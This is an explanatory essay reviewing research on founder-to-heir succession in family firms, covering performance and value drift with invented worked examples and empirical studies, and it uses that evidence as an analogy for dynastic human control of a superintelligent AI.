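# Founder-to-heir succession in family firms, and what it suggests about dynastic control of a powerful AI

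## Family firms, succession and why the question is asked about AI

A family firm is a company in which the founder or the founder's relatives hold enough votes to decide who runs it. Most are small, but the French luxury house Hermès and the Danish toy maker LEGO are also family firms. A succession happens when the founder dies or steps down and somebody else takes over. An heir is a successor related by blood, marriage or adoption to the founder or to the departing chief executive. A professional CEO is a chief executive unrelated to the controlling family.

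An heir may run a family firm less well than the founder did, or may pursue different goals. Researchers have a great deal of data on how firms perform under heirs, but much less on whether heirs keep the founder's priorities. Both possibilities matter to the newer question of what would happen if a family controlled a very powerful AI system and passed that control down. Nobody has observed a family passing on a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, so evidence from companies can inform this question only by analogy.

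### Ownership, control and the chief executive's job

An owner has a claim on a share of the company's profits. Control is the power to decide what the company does, including who manages it. The chief executive manages it. In a small workshop, one person usually has ownership, control and management and hands them over together, but in larger firms they can change hands separately.

*What is a Family Firm and Why Does It Matter?* (Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra, 2025) describes well-known companies where families have kept their influence while outsiders held top management jobs. More than 70 members of the Hermès family own about 70% of the company's shares, and a family trust protects their control. The chief executive, Axel Dumas, belongs to the sixth generation, but he replaced Patrick Thomas, a professional CEO, and the family kept ownership and control during Thomas's tenure. At Roche,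 the Swiss drug maker, the founding families have a large stake and steer long-term strategy from the board, while professional managers fill the executive posts.

The founding family of Suzuki, the Japanese car maker, has held an average stake below 1% for more than 70 years, yet relatives have run the company for most of that time. Osamu Suzuki, a former chief executive, joined the family through an arranged marriage to the eldest daughter of the company's second chief executive. Suzuki is an unusual case of dynastic control, meaning control that passes from generation to generation within one family, because a definition based on shares or votes would exclude it.

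Legal devices can also give a family more control than its share of ownership. In a dual-class structure, one class of shares, usually the founder's, carries more votes per share than the class sold to the public. A pyramid has a similar effect through a chain of companies. Suppose a family owns 51% of a holding company, which in turn owns 51% of a manufacturer. The family can outvote everyone else at both levels, but its claim on the manufacturer's profits is only 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%.

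Families tend to keep control of their firms. ECGI's *Tracing Ownership Changes in Europe's Private Firms* finds that 5.7% of the family-owned firms in its sample change control each year, compared with 14% of firms controlled by private equity funds, banks and other financial institutions.

It is less clear how often families also keep the chief executive's job. The consultancy Deloitte (2026) surveyed family businesses and reported that 13% had an external professional as chief executive, a share it projected would double to 26% after the next succession. According to Tageblatt's *Die Hälfte aller großen Unternehmen sind Familienunternehmen* (2026), a study by WIFO, an economic research institute in Vienna, found that families personally run less than a quarter of Europe's large family firms, which suggests far more outside management. These figures are hard to reconcile. The samples differ,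 and Deloitte's figure may leave out unrelated managers promoted from within.

### How common family control is

The number of family firms depends heavily on the definition used. Bennedsen and colleagues found 29 definitions in 122 papers. Some require the family to own more than half of the shares and others only a single share, with 10% a common threshold. Only 8% of the papers require any intention to pass the firm on within the family.

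The number of firms that count as family firms depends heavily on the definition. Between 1994 and 2000, 37% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, qualified if a stake above 5% was enough. The share drops to 19% if the firm must also meet a test of family succession, and to 7% if several relatives must be involved as well. Microsoft under Bill Gates passes the loosest test, but Bennedsen and colleagues would call it a founder-controlled firm because Gates never planned for his children to take over. Their objection is fair for choosing samples and matters when comparing performance. When the subject is succession, it still makes sense to include founders, because every dynasty begins with a founder in control and outsiders often cannot tell at that stage what the founder will decide.

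Estimates for listed companies vary just as much. Bennedsen and colleagues cite 54% for public firms worldwide. Aminadav and Papaioannou (2019), in *Corporate Control Across the World*, found a country average of 17.5% among 42,700 listed firms in 127 countries between 2007 and 2012. Including firms whose private owners they could not identify roughly doubles that average. Some of the higher figures come from narrower samples. For example, Pérez-González, in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, cites earlier work that put the family share at over 53% among companies worth at least $500 million in 27 countries.

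The index provider MSCI calls a company controlled if one holder or group has at least 30% of the votes. By that test, 36% of the companies in its world index were controlled in July 2025, according to MSCI's *How Ownership Can Shape Outcomes* (2025). MSCI does not separate families from states or other controlling owners, so the family share must be smaller. The safest estimate seems to be that families control between a sixth and a third of listed companies, given the breadth of Aminadav and Papaioannou's data, though those data are now old.

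Most companies are family firms when all companies are counted, including unlisted ones. Tageblatt reports WIFO's estimates that family firms make up 98% of all businesses in Europe and employ 76% of workers. They account for 83% of companies with 50 to 250 staff and more than half of larger ones. A foundation for family businesses commissioned the study.

Knüpfer (2026), in *Anatomy of Family Firms in Finland*, used tax and company registers to trace the owners of 106,000 active Finnish companies. Family firms accounted for 73% of the companies, 42% of employment and 22% of assets. Among companies with at least 50 staff, only 35% were family firms, far below WIFO's European figures. The definition of a family firm probably explains more of this gap than national differences do, because WIFO found that European countries vary only slightly. Knüpfer generally requires a family to own over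 half of a private company, with lower thresholds for listed and very large firms. He also puts foreign-controlled companies in a separate group without knowing who ultimately owns them, so the Finnish subsidiary of a German family firm would count as non-family.

Family control is also less common among larger companies. Family firms account for 18% of employment in Finnish companies with 500 or more staff. WIFO found fewer family firms in fields that are heavily regulated or need a lot of capital.

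### Losing performance and losing values

An invented company makes the two kinds of loss easier to distinguish. Marta Velde founds a firm that makes water pumps, and she keeps 60% of the votes. She promises, though not in any contract, to keep the original factory open in the town where she started and to sell pumps to village clinics at cost. She retires at seventy.

Suppose Marta's son Jonas takes over. He grew up with both promises and keeps them, but he orders too much stock, loses his best engineers and misses delivery dates, and profits fall. Now suppose her daughter Ines takes over instead. She is a better manager than her mother was. She moves production somewhere cheaper, shuts the old factory and charges the clinics the full price, and profits rise. An investor who saw only the accounts would call Jonas the failure, but Marta might well disagree, because he kept the promises and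 Ines broke them.

The accounts can mislead in a subtler way. If wages in Marta's town rise sharply, a competent heir who keeps the factory open will report lower profits because of the promise, and will look like Jonas on paper. A fall in profit can therefore come from lost ability, kept values or both, and telling them apart takes evidence about what the heir did.

Value drift is a change, for better or worse, in the priorities that guide an organisation as time passes or people are replaced. If Marta's unwritten promise had been to keep trade unions out of the factory, many people would be glad if Ines dropped it. Whether an heir has kept the founder's priorities is a separate question from whether those priorities were worth keeping.

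### How researchers measure performance

The usual measure is operating return on assets (OROA), which is operating profit divided by total assets. Marta's firm has assets of €100 million and an operating profit of €14 million, so its OROA is 14%, close to the average Pérez-González found in 335 listed American companies just before succession.

Under Jonas the profit drops to €10 million and the OROA falls from 14% to 10%. This is a fall of four percentage points, or about 29 per cent. Studies of family succession use both measures. Pérez-González reports a shortfall under family successors of 14 per cent, while *Inside the Family Firm*, a study of Danish companies by Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), reports one of at least four percentage points. For a firm with an OROA of 14%, the Danish figure is larger, because a fall of 14 per cent would be only about two percentage points.

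Researchers often adjust a firm's OROA for industry conditions by subtracting the industry median. If the median pump maker's OROA fell from 11% to 8% in the same years, Marta's firm went from three points above its industry to two points above. Most of the fall under Jonas would then reflect a bad market for pumps.

The market-to-book ratio compares what investors think a firm is worth with the accounting value of its assets. Marta's firm has debts of €40 million, and investors value its shares at €108 million. Leaving aside some details of tax accounting, the ratio is (40 + 108) ÷ 100, or 1.48, which is also the average in Pérez-González's sample. If the shares fall to €84 million under Jonas, the ratio falls by about 16 per cent, to 1.24. Unlike OROA, which covers only a past year, the ratio also reflects what investors expect to happen next.

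| | Marta | Jonas | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | €100m | €100m | €100m |
| Operating profit | €14m | €10m | €17m |
| OROA | 14% | 10% | 17% |
| Market value of shares | €108m | €84m | €126m |
| Market-to-book ratio | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.66 |
| Both promises kept | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers can fill in the financial rows for thousands of real companies, but the last row is much harder. Bennedsen and colleagues were able to assemble data on 5,334 Danish successions between 1994 and 2002 because Danish law made every limited company disclose its assets and profits. The law did not require sales or staff numbers, so someone working from those records would see Jonas's profits fall but would have no reliable way to see whether the old factory had closed. Most of the private firms also have no share price, so researchers can't calculate a market-to-book ratio and rely on OROA and similar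 measures instead.

### Why the question is asked of AI

Some people who expect a superintelligence would rather have humans control it than have it pursue goals that nobody chose, which they fear could happen if its training goes wrong. Part of that preference applies to almost any human controller, because people need food and company, fear pain, and mostly grow up caring about somebody. The rest depends on who the controller is. A person might accept control by a founder with a long record of restraint and object strongly to control by a stranger. But founders die or retire, and a superintelligence could outlast them. If control then passes within the family, anyone who trusted the founder also has to trust a child or grandchild, who may not have been born when the founder took control.

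Family firms provide many recorded handovers from founder to heir. Researchers can use them to study whether heirs are as able as founders and whether they want the same things. The argument for a human controller depends more on what heirs want, where the evidence is thinner. The worry about inherited power is much older than this research. Pérez-González opens his article with Thomas Paine's 1776 complaint that hereditary monarchy keeps "giving mankind an ass for a lion". Paine was writing about rule over a country, which in some ways is closer to controlling a superintelligence than running an ordinary company is. No family has inherited a superintelligence, so how much of the evidence from family firms applies depends on how closely such an inheritance would resemble theirs.

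## Why an heir might differ from a founder: theory

Most theories of succession are about how well an heir will run the firm. Some give reasons to expect an heir to do worse than the founder or a hired manager, and others to expect no loss. Fewer theories address whether an heir will want the same things as the founder, and the main one comes from the economics of culture, not from research on companies.

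### Regression to the mean

Very tall parents tend to have tall children, but the children are usually shorter than their parents. Francis Galton described this pattern in 1886, and statisticians call it regression to the mean. Pérez-González suggests that managerial ability may follow it too. Someone who built a large company is probably far above average in whatever ability that took. Their child will typically be above average as well, but less exceptional.

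Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and Marta Velde, the pump maker, is 3 standard deviations above average, as about one person in 740 is. Suppose also that the correlation between a parent's ability and a child's is 0.5, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

1. Marta's children will on average be at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
2. Individual children vary around 1.5 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87.
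3. To match Marta, a child has to be 1.5 above that average, which is 1.5 ÷ 0.87 = 1.73 of these smaller standard deviations. About 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.
4. The best of three random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the middle. The best of three children should therefore be at about 1.5 + 0.85 × 0.87 = 2.2.

The best of 100 people drawn at random from the whole population would be at about 2.5. Step 4 slightly overestimates the best of the three children, because siblings share a second parent and a home and so differ less than three independent draws would.

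The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Parent-child correlation | Average child | Chance that a child matches the founder | Best of three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4% | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.5% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 16% | 2.9 |

The best of three children beats the best of 100 strangers, on average, if the correlation between parent and child ability is above about 0.61. The true correlation is uncertain because managerial ability is hard to measure. In *Dynastic Management*, Caselli and Gennaioli (2003) used 0.40, a figure from studies of IQ, and noted that estimates for income are similar. The gap also widens with each generation. At a correlation of 0.5, Marta's grandchildren would average only 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, assuming that only their parents' ability affected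 their own.

### The small pool of candidates

A family that insists on an heir has few people to choose from. Pérez-González quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who compared the practice to choosing an Olympic team from the eldest sons of the champions of twenty years earlier.

The example above presents heirs more favorably than Buffett did. In it, the best of Marta's three children is about as able as the best of 50 random strangers. But companies usually choose a chief executive from people who have spent decades competing with other managers, so even an average candidate may be very able.

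But a board has to recognise the best candidate. If its judgement of 100 strangers has a correlation of 0.6 with their real ability, the person it picks will average 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, no better than Marta's average child. Parents have watched their children for decades and may judge them more accurately, unless affection biases them. Some families also add candidates by adopting an adult or bringing in a son-in-law.

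Regression to the mean affects companies as well as people. Luck usually accounts for part of a founder's record, so profits tend to fall after an unusually good run, whoever takes over. A drop after the founder leaves is therefore weak evidence against the heir. Comparing heirs with unrelated successors is more informative.

### The Carnegie conjecture

Even an able heir may make little effort. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1891 that a parent who leaves a son enormous wealth generally "deadens the talents and energies of the son". Economists call this the Carnegie conjecture.

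*The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) used American tax records to test whether large inheritances lead people to stop working. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Report Says Legacy May Stall Heirs' Motivation*, the study matched the estates of people who died in 1982 to their heirs' tax returns for 1982 and 1985. It excluded heirs younger than 19 or older than 58 to avoid confusing the effect with ordinary retirement. Of the heirs who received more than $150,000, 18% stopped working, compared with 10% of those who received between $25,000 and $150,000 and 4.5% of those who received less.

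*Beyond Andrew Carnegie*, a later study of the same kind by Mikow and Berkowitz, found no such pattern. It followed the children of wealthy Americans who died in 1988 or 1989. Among single-income heirs who had been working, 17.5% of those who inherited up to $200,000 had stopped working three years later, compared with 13.7% of those who inherited more. When Mikow and Berkowitz sorted the 1982 data in the same way, the figures were 6.4% and 18.1%. They could find both years' tax returns for only about a third of beneficiaries, which is a serious gap in their own data. They also note that children who expect an inheritance may cut back on work before it arrives.

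Larger and newer datasets suggest that inheriting reduces earnings modestly. *Inheritance and Labor Supply* (2026) covers 135,150 inheritances in Switzerland and finds that earnings fall at all ages, most of all between 55 and 64, when many heirs retire early. The effect is smaller than that of a lottery win of similar size, as one would expect if heirs partly anticipate the money. *Parental Death, Inheritance, and Labor Supply in the United States* (2025) estimates that wages fall by about 2% after the death of a last parent. An inheritance can also have the opposite effect by paying for a business that the heir could not otherwise have started, as IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply* explains.

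This evidence is only loosely connected to running a family firm. Most of these heirs inherited money rather than a company, and a family would be unlikely to choose a successor who had stopped working. Carnegie worried about the effects of growing up rich, but a study that starts in the year of a parent's death cannot measure how twenty or thirty years of expecting the money had already affected the heir.

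### Why a founder might choose the weaker manager

In *Family Firms*, Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer (2003) model why a founder might appoint an heir despite knowing that an outsider would manage the firm better. They assume that the outsider is better, so their model is not evidence that heirs are worse.

This example illustrates the model with invented numbers. A founder owns a whole firm and must decide who will run it and how many shares to sell. The firm would earn 100 under an outside manager and 70 under the heir. The outsider could earn 10 elsewhere and won't take the job for less. The founder also gets pleasure worth 10 from having the family in charge, which Burkart and colleagues call the "amenity potential" of control. The heir is worth 70 + 10 = 80 to the founder, and the outsider is worth at most 100 − 10 = 90.

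However, whoever runs the firm can divert some of its income, for example through an inflated salary or favourable deals with a company of their own, though the law limits how much. If the heir does this, the family as a whole loses nothing. Investors expect the diversion and pay less for their shares, but the family gains the same amount from the diverted income, so the heir is worth 80 however weak the law is.

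An outside manager who diverts money takes it from the founder. If the firm's income is 100 and the law limits diversion to 10% of it, the manager can take no more than the 10 he would have required as pay. The founder then sells all the shares and ends up with 90. If the law is looser, the founder has to watch the manager to keep his takings down to 10. Small shareholders won't bother, so the founder keeps a block large enough to make watching worthwhile. But if the block is too large, the manager will expect very close supervision and refuse the job.

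In the model, the cost of watching rises with the square of the share of income that the founder has to protect. Suppose it is 62.5 × (*d* − 0.1)², where *d* is the share that the law lets a manager divert:

| Share the law lets a manager divert | Cost of watching | Value of the outsider | Value of the heir | Founder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 90 | 80 | Outsider; sell all shares |
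| 30% | 2.5 | 87.5 | 80 | Outsider; keep 25% of shares |
| 50% | 10 | 80 | 80 | Either |
| 60% | 15.6 | 74.4 | 80 | Heir |

Weak legal protection therefore leads the founder to choose the heir, even though the firm would earn 30 more under the outsider. The law makes no difference at the extremes. With these numbers, a founder who valued family control at more than 20 would always choose the heir, and one whose firm would earn less than 30 under the heir would always hire the outsider. Burkart and colleagues also consider a founder who joins the manager in cheating the small shareholders. Hiring an outsider then becomes less attractive, because the founder spends more effort fighting over what they take.

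Consistent with this theory, *Family Firms and Contractual Institutions* (2019) finds that across 134 regions in 11 European countries, family management is more common in small firms and in places where people cannot rely on contracts. Family-managed firms are on average 25% less productive than professionally managed ones. Part of that gap must come from the kinds of firm that choose family management, so it does not measure the effect of having a relative in charge.

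The model is of limited use for the question of values because Burkart and colleagues treat the founder and the heir as a single party with the same interests. It cannot represent a daughter like Ines, who raises profits by breaking her mother's promises.

### The cost to a whole economy

Caselli and Gennaioli asked what happens to a country in which many firms stay with untalented heirs. In their model, such an heir would sell to a talented outsider, but the outsider needs a loan. Where courts can recover little from people who default, lenders refuse and the heir keeps the firm. Hiring a manager is also risky, because these courts cannot stop him from stealing.

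They assumed that one person in ten has managerial talent. With a parent-child correlation of 0.40, a talented parent has a talented child 46% of the time. They also assumed that a talented manager gets about a third more output from the same workers and machines. In their simulations, the country with the weakest courts reached 60% of the productivity of the country with the strongest. The real gap is wider, since a country near the bottom of the world ranking has about 30% of the productivity of one near the top. Inherited management alone could therefore explain 40 of the 70 percentage points, or about 57% of the gap. When courts in the simulations could seize half of a defaulter's resources, every untalented heir sold the firm and the productivity loss disappeared.

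The 57% is best read as a rough upper estimate. Caselli and Gennaioli based the difference in talent on an early finding by Pérez-González that return on assets fell by 20% after family successions. His published shortfall of 14% would imply a smaller loss. Because the simulation starts from his result, it is not separate evidence that heirs manage badly, but it does show how losses in single firms could add up.

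### The case for heirs

Stewardship theory assumes a manager who identifies with the organisation and takes satisfaction in its success. He doesn't need to be watched, unlike the outsider in Burkart and colleagues' model, who steals whatever he can get away with. Pérez-González cites 1997 work by James Davis and others that describes family chief executives as stewards of this kind, and other work on how shame, guilt and pressure from relatives can make people work harder. These motives are a reply to Carnegie's argument about inherited wealth. Jonas may be rich enough never to work, but if he ruins the pump company, he ruins something that bears his name, and he will still have to face his mother and sister.

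Heirs may also plan further ahead. Suppose a new pump would cost €2 million a year for six years and then earn €5 million a year. A hired chief executive who expects to leave after five years would see only costs. Jonas expects to be in charge for 25 years, so he would see €12 million of costs and €95 million of income. The family chief executives in Pérez-González's sample were on average eight years younger at appointment than the unrelated ones, which gives them time for a longer tenure but also means they have less experience. But a long horizon may come from the owners rather than the manager. A family that keeps control can tell a professional CEO to build the new pump, and can pay him in a way that rewards him for doing so.

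A child who grows up around a business may also learn things that are useful only in that firm, such as which suppliers are reliable and why an earlier product failed. In the ability example, the best of three children was only about 0.3 standard deviations behind the best of 100 strangers, so a fairly small advantage from this knowledge would close the gap. Caselli and Gennaioli accept that such knowledge exists but doubt that it explains much, because family management is far more common in poor countries and they see no reason for the knowledge to matter more there. They also describe a model by Bhattacharya and Ravikumar in which a family's special skill stays fixed while the firm grows. The skill becomes less valuable relative to the firm's size, until the family does better by selling or hiring a professional.

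Trust could help too. Marta's workers may have turned down better-paid jobs because they believed her promise to keep the factory open. Economists call an unwritten promise like this an implicit contract, and it holds only while the people in charge honour it. If the workers expect Marta's children to honour it as she did, they have a reason to stay loyal after she retires. They may trust an outsider less. In this way, keeping the founder's values could also protect performance.

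Family ties, however, make a relative harder to dismiss than a professional CEO. Pérez-González quotes the family-business researcher Ivan Lansberg on founders who must either keep an incompetent relative in the firm or damage their relationship with part of the family.

### How values pass from parent to child

Stewardship theory explains why an heir might care about the firm, but not why the heir would care about the same things as the founder. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier's *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001) addresses the second question more directly, though it is about how traits such as religious belief survive in a population, not about company succession.

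In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents want what is good for their children but judge it by their own values. A devout parent would like a devout child. Parents can therefore spend time and effort on passing on a trait, and they succeed with some probability *d*. If they fail, the child copies somebody at random from the surrounding population, in which a share *q* has the trait. The chance that the child ends up with the parent's trait is:

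*d* + (1 − *d*) × *q*

Parents can raise *d* by making more effort, and they weigh that effort against the risk that their child will pick up a different trait. The risk is small when nearly everyone shares the parents' trait, so they can rely on society to pass it on, but they have to work harder when the trait is rare. This helps explain how small religious and ethnic minorities can last for centuries.

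Suppose Marta believes that a company owes something to the poor, but only 10% of people around her children agree. Suppose also that a parent's best choice of *d*, the chance of passing on a trait directly, is two-thirds of the share of people who lack the trait. Marta then makes enough effort to succeed 60% of the time. When she fails, the child still has a 10% chance of picking up the belief from others, so each child shares it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. If 80% of people agreed with her, she would pass it on directly only 13% of the time, but each child's overall chance of sharing it would rise to 83%.

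If the family ignores this belief when it picks successors, the chance that three in a row all hold it is 0.64³, or about 26%. If each parent has three children and picks one who holds the belief, the chance rises to about 87%, because at least one of the three will hold it about 95% of the time. This assumes that each child's outcome is independent and that parents can tell which children are sincere. So a small pool of children may be less of a problem for a single belief than for exceptional ability. But the family has to choose one person for both, and the ablest child may not share the belief.

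A founder's life may make these numbers worse. Someone who spends every evening at the factory has less time for raising children, which makes it harder to instill values in them. The heirs may also grow up mainly among other rich children, whose values could differ considerably from those of the town where the founder started. And if a value is a matter of degree, regression to the mean applies to it as well, so the children of an unusually generous founder will probably be less generous. The size of the loss depends on how closely children's values match their parents', which surveys can measure.

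### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories predict lower profits under an heir, so a fall in profits does not show which is right. Signs of ability, such as academic records, can help distinguish them. If the problem is a lack of talent, heirs with strong records should do about as well as outsiders. If wealth has weakened heirs' effort, even those with strong records should fall short, and they should work less. Theories about stewardship and long horizons need to be tested over more years, because an investment that pays off after ten years lowers profits in the first three.

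| Theory | Prediction about performance | Prediction about values |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Heirs are on average less able than founders, most of all after an exceptional founder | Unusual values weaken in the same way |
| Small pool | Heirs do worse than outsiders, but the gap shrinks when a family has more candidates | None |
| Carnegie conjecture | Heirs work less hard, including able ones, and greater wealth makes this worse | None about the founder's priorities |
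| Burkart and colleagues | Families appoint weaker heirs where the law protects investors poorly | None; the model assumes shared interests |
| Caselli and Gennaioli | Countries lose most where untalented heirs cannot easily sell | None |
| Stewardship and long horizons | Heirs match or beat outsiders over long periods and invest more patiently | Heirs care about the firm's survival and name |
| Firm-specific knowledge | Heirs do best where they have learned the business from inside, with less advantage as the firm grows | None |
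| Trust | Heirs keep the loyalty of workers and suppliers, and do well where it matters most | Heirs honour unwritten promises more often than outsiders |
| Bisin and Verdier | None | Heirs share the founder's values more often than strangers do, but not always, and rare values depend most on the parents' effort |

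## Comparisons of founder-run and heir-run firms

The simplest way to test these theories is to compare many firms run by founders, heirs and professional CEOs in the same years. Early comparisons of large American companies gave conflicting results on whether family firms did better than others. Much of the conflict disappears once researchers separate firms whose founder is still active from firms that have passed to heirs.

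### Large American companies

Anderson and Reeb (2003), in *Founding-Family Ownership and Firm Performance*, expected founding families to harm performance but found the opposite. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantages of Family Ownership*, they studied 403 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 1992 to 1999, excluding banks and utilities. They classed 141 as family firms because the founding family held shares or sat on the board. After adjusting for size, age, industry and other differences, they found that the family's presence was associated with a return on assets of 16.05% instead of 15.05%. These figures are higher than OROA would be because they measured profit before depreciation. Investors also valued family firms about 10% more highly relative to their assets. Firms with a family member as chief executive did better than those with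 an outsider.

But that family member could be either a founder or an heir. Villalonga and Amit separated the two in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value* (2005). They followed 508 Fortune 500 companies from 1994 to 2000 and counted a company as a family firm if the founder or a relative was an officer or director or owned at least 5% of the shares. They measured each firm's value by Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its assets, which they estimated with the market-to-book ratio. The table shows the average ratio by who held the top two jobs. A firm-year is one firm observed for one year.

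| Chief executive | Chairman | Market-to-book ratio | Firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Founder | 3.12 | 215 |
| Professional | Founder | 2.81 | 73 |
| Heir | Founder | 1.61 | 10 |
| Heir | Heir | 1.74 | 306 |
| Professional | Heir | 1.81 | 78 |
| Professional | Professional | 1.94 | 359 |
| Non-family firms | | 1.95 | 1,767 |

Only the firms with an active founder, and no heir as chief executive, were worth clearly more than non-family firms. The average for all family chief executives is 2.30, which is also well above the non-family figure. Grouping founders with heirs makes family management look good even though the heirs' firms were worth less than average. This probably explains much of Anderson and Reeb's favourable result for investors' valuations.

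Firms with a founder as chairman and a professional CEO were worth nearly as much as those the founder ran, and chance could explain the difference. Villalonga and Amit suggest that some founders contribute vision or scientific talent without being especially good managers. Firms with a founder as chairman and an heir as CEO did not show the same benefit, but the sample included only ten firm-years of this kind, too few to conclude much.

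The damage also seems confined to one generation. Firms run by the founder's children had a ratio 0.38 below that of non-family firms, while those run by the third generation, or by the fourth and later, were about level with non-family firms. If regression to the mean were the only cause, the grandchildren should have done worse than the children. However, a family with a weak grandchild may already have sold the firm or let it shrink out of the Fortune 500.

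Extra voting power made a difference only in founder-run firms. Those with dual-class shares, pyramids or similar devices had an average ratio of 2.44, compared with 3.42 for those without. Villalonga and Amit interpret this as a discount that investors apply because a founder with extra votes can take benefits at their expense, though the estimate is imprecise. Heir-run firms averaged 1.75 with such devices and 1.72 without. Villalonga and Amit suggest that later generations may use them mainly to keep control as the firm grows.

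Villalonga and Amit conclude that heirs destroy value, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that founders add it. When they measured each firm against its industry and adjusted for other differences, founder-run firms still led non-family firms by 0.51 with extra votes and 1.15 without. Heir-run firms were 0.11 ahead with extra votes and 0.13 behind without, and chance could explain both figures. A safer conclusion is that firms lose the founder's advantage under an heir and may or may not fall below comparable non-family firms.

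### Canada and Europe

Morck, Stangeland and Yeung studied 246 listed companies among Canada's 500 largest in *Inherited Wealth, Corporate Control, and Economic Growth* (2000). They sorted firms by who controlled the votes, not by who was chief executive, so some heir-controlled firms may have had professional managers. Heirs controlled 44 firms and founders controlled 27, while 53 had no shareholder with 20% of the votes. Many of the firms had no Canadian rival of similar size, so they compared the firms' results for 1984 to 1989 with American industry averages and with American firms of similar size and age.

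Canadian firms controlled by heirs earned less on their sales and assets than those with no controlling shareholder. Their return on sales was also about three percentage points lower than that of founder-controlled firms. Their return on assets was one to two points lower than that of founder-controlled firms, but the sample was so small that this gap could easily be due to chance. Founder-controlled firms also earned somewhat less than firms with no controlling shareholder, so the large advantage of American founders did not appear in Canadian profits.

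Morck and colleagues suspected that pyramids made matters worse. In one of their examples, a branch of the Bronfman family controlled Imperial Windsor Group through a chain of eleven other companies, with only a 0.03% stake in its profits. A family in that position bears almost none of the losses from a bad decision. But the results were similar with and without firms in pyramids, so they don't support the suspicion.

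They also compared economic growth in 39 countries. Growth from 1994 to 1996 was slower where billionaire heirs held more wealth relative to GDP, and faster where self-made billionaires did. After adjusting for income, investment and education, they estimated that a country whose billionaire heirs held wealth equal to 3.3% of GDP grew almost one percentage point a year more slowly than a country with no billionaire heirs. Average growth was 4.2%. Three years is a short period, and the result for founders may partly reflect fast growth creating new billionaires.

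Heirs' priorities may explain some of the low profits. Morck and colleagues describe a disagreement in the Wallenberg family's Swedish business group. Its top professional manager told a reporter that the group would sell companies that could not deliver value. Peter Wallenberg, the head of the family, replied that the group would go to "very great lengths to resuscitate a company". A family that rescues weak companies will report lower returns while the rescue lasts, whether it acts out of loyalty to the workers, pride or poor judgement.

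Barontini and Caprio found a milder pattern in 675 listed companies from 11 countries in continental Europe. Founder-controlled firms had higher valuations and profits than non-family firms, as did firms whose heirs sat on the board but didn't run the company. Firms with an heir as chief executive did about as well as non-family firms. In France, even firms run by heirs seem to have outperformed non-family firms.

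### Averages across many studies

Kosmidou's 2020 meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic examination of the relationship between family firm generational involvement and performance*, combined the results of 43 studies, with 51 separate samples and 18,802 family firms. Later-generation firms performed worse than first-generation ones, but Kosmidou describes the relationship as small. It was stronger in young firms than in old ones, and in private firms than in listed ones.

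Small effects of this kind are of little use for predicting how any particular family's firm will perform. Suppose the correlation between being a later-generation firm and performance were −0.1, a common benchmark for a small effect, and half of all family firms were in later generations. Generation would then account for 1% of the variation in performance. A randomly chosen later-generation firm would still outperform a randomly chosen first-generation firm about 44% of the time.

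Kosmidou's result also depends on how researchers measured generation and performance. Magrelli (2022) reviewed 253 papers on generations and found several competing uses of the word "generation". One study might count the generation that owns the shares, and another the generation of the chief executive. In Villalonga and Amit's data, the second-generation shortfall is clear only when they classify firms by the generation of the person in charge.

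Comparisons of all family firms with other firms produce even smaller average effects. Wagner, Block and colleagues (2015) cite a 2012 meta-analysis by O'Boyle, Pollack and Rutherford that found an effect of 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that gains under founders cancel out losses under heirs.

More recent data are less favourable to family firms. *Family Involvement and Firm Performance* (2024) covers 3,322 listed firms in 32 countries and finds that family ownership and family management both have negative effects on performance on average. The effect of ownership is weaker in countries with good institutions. According to Columbia Business School, the data run from 2007 to 2015, and the measure of family management includes both founders and relatives. The negative average is therefore hard to attribute to heirs alone. It also conflicts with Anderson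 and Reeb's finding for the United States in the 1990s. The difference in countries and years may explain the conflict, but neither study settles the question.

### Founders, entrenched families and unusual trading

All of these studies measure profits or market value. *Not All Family Firms Are Alike* (Cumming, Hernandez and Ji, 2026) instead measures how often trading in a company's shares looks suspicious, using data on 1,772 American companies between 2007 and 2018.

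The measure comes from SMARTS, a surveillance system that stock exchanges and regulators use. For each half hour of the trading day, the system compares five figures with those for the same half hour on the previous 30 trading days: the value of shares traded, the number of shares traded, the change in price, and two measures of the gap between buying and selling prices. It records a flag if at least three of the five differ from their usual level by more than three standard deviations. The average company had about eight flags a year.

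Firms run by their founder had 9.5% fewer flags than other firms, after adjusting for size, volatility and many other characteristics. Firms with relatives both in senior management and on the board had 21.3% more. Firms under what Cumming and colleagues call deep family control had 47.1% more. In these firms, a family has at least 20% of the votes, holds management and board positions, and has had more than one generation involved in the firm. The researchers argue that founders protect the firm's reputation, while entrenched families escape outside scrutiny.

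The evidence that founders themselves keep flags low is weak. Flags did not increase when founders left, whether an heir or a professional CEO took over, and if anything they fell. This suggests that founders may tend to run the kinds of firm that attract fewer flags, though handovers from founder to heir were rare in the sample. Having an heir as chief executive made no clear difference by itself.

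The estimate for deep family control is based on 21 firm-years from only four companies, so it could reflect something peculiar to those companies, even though it holds up when Cumming and colleagues compare the same firms over time. A flag doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules. The data also don't identify who made the trades, so unrelated investors could have caused every flag.

### Do few family firms reach the third generation?

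People often say that few family firms survive to the third generation. The usual source is a 1987 study by John Ward, an American researcher on family business. He looked at about 200 manufacturers operating in Illinois in 1924 and found that about 13% were still independent companies owned by the same family in 1984.

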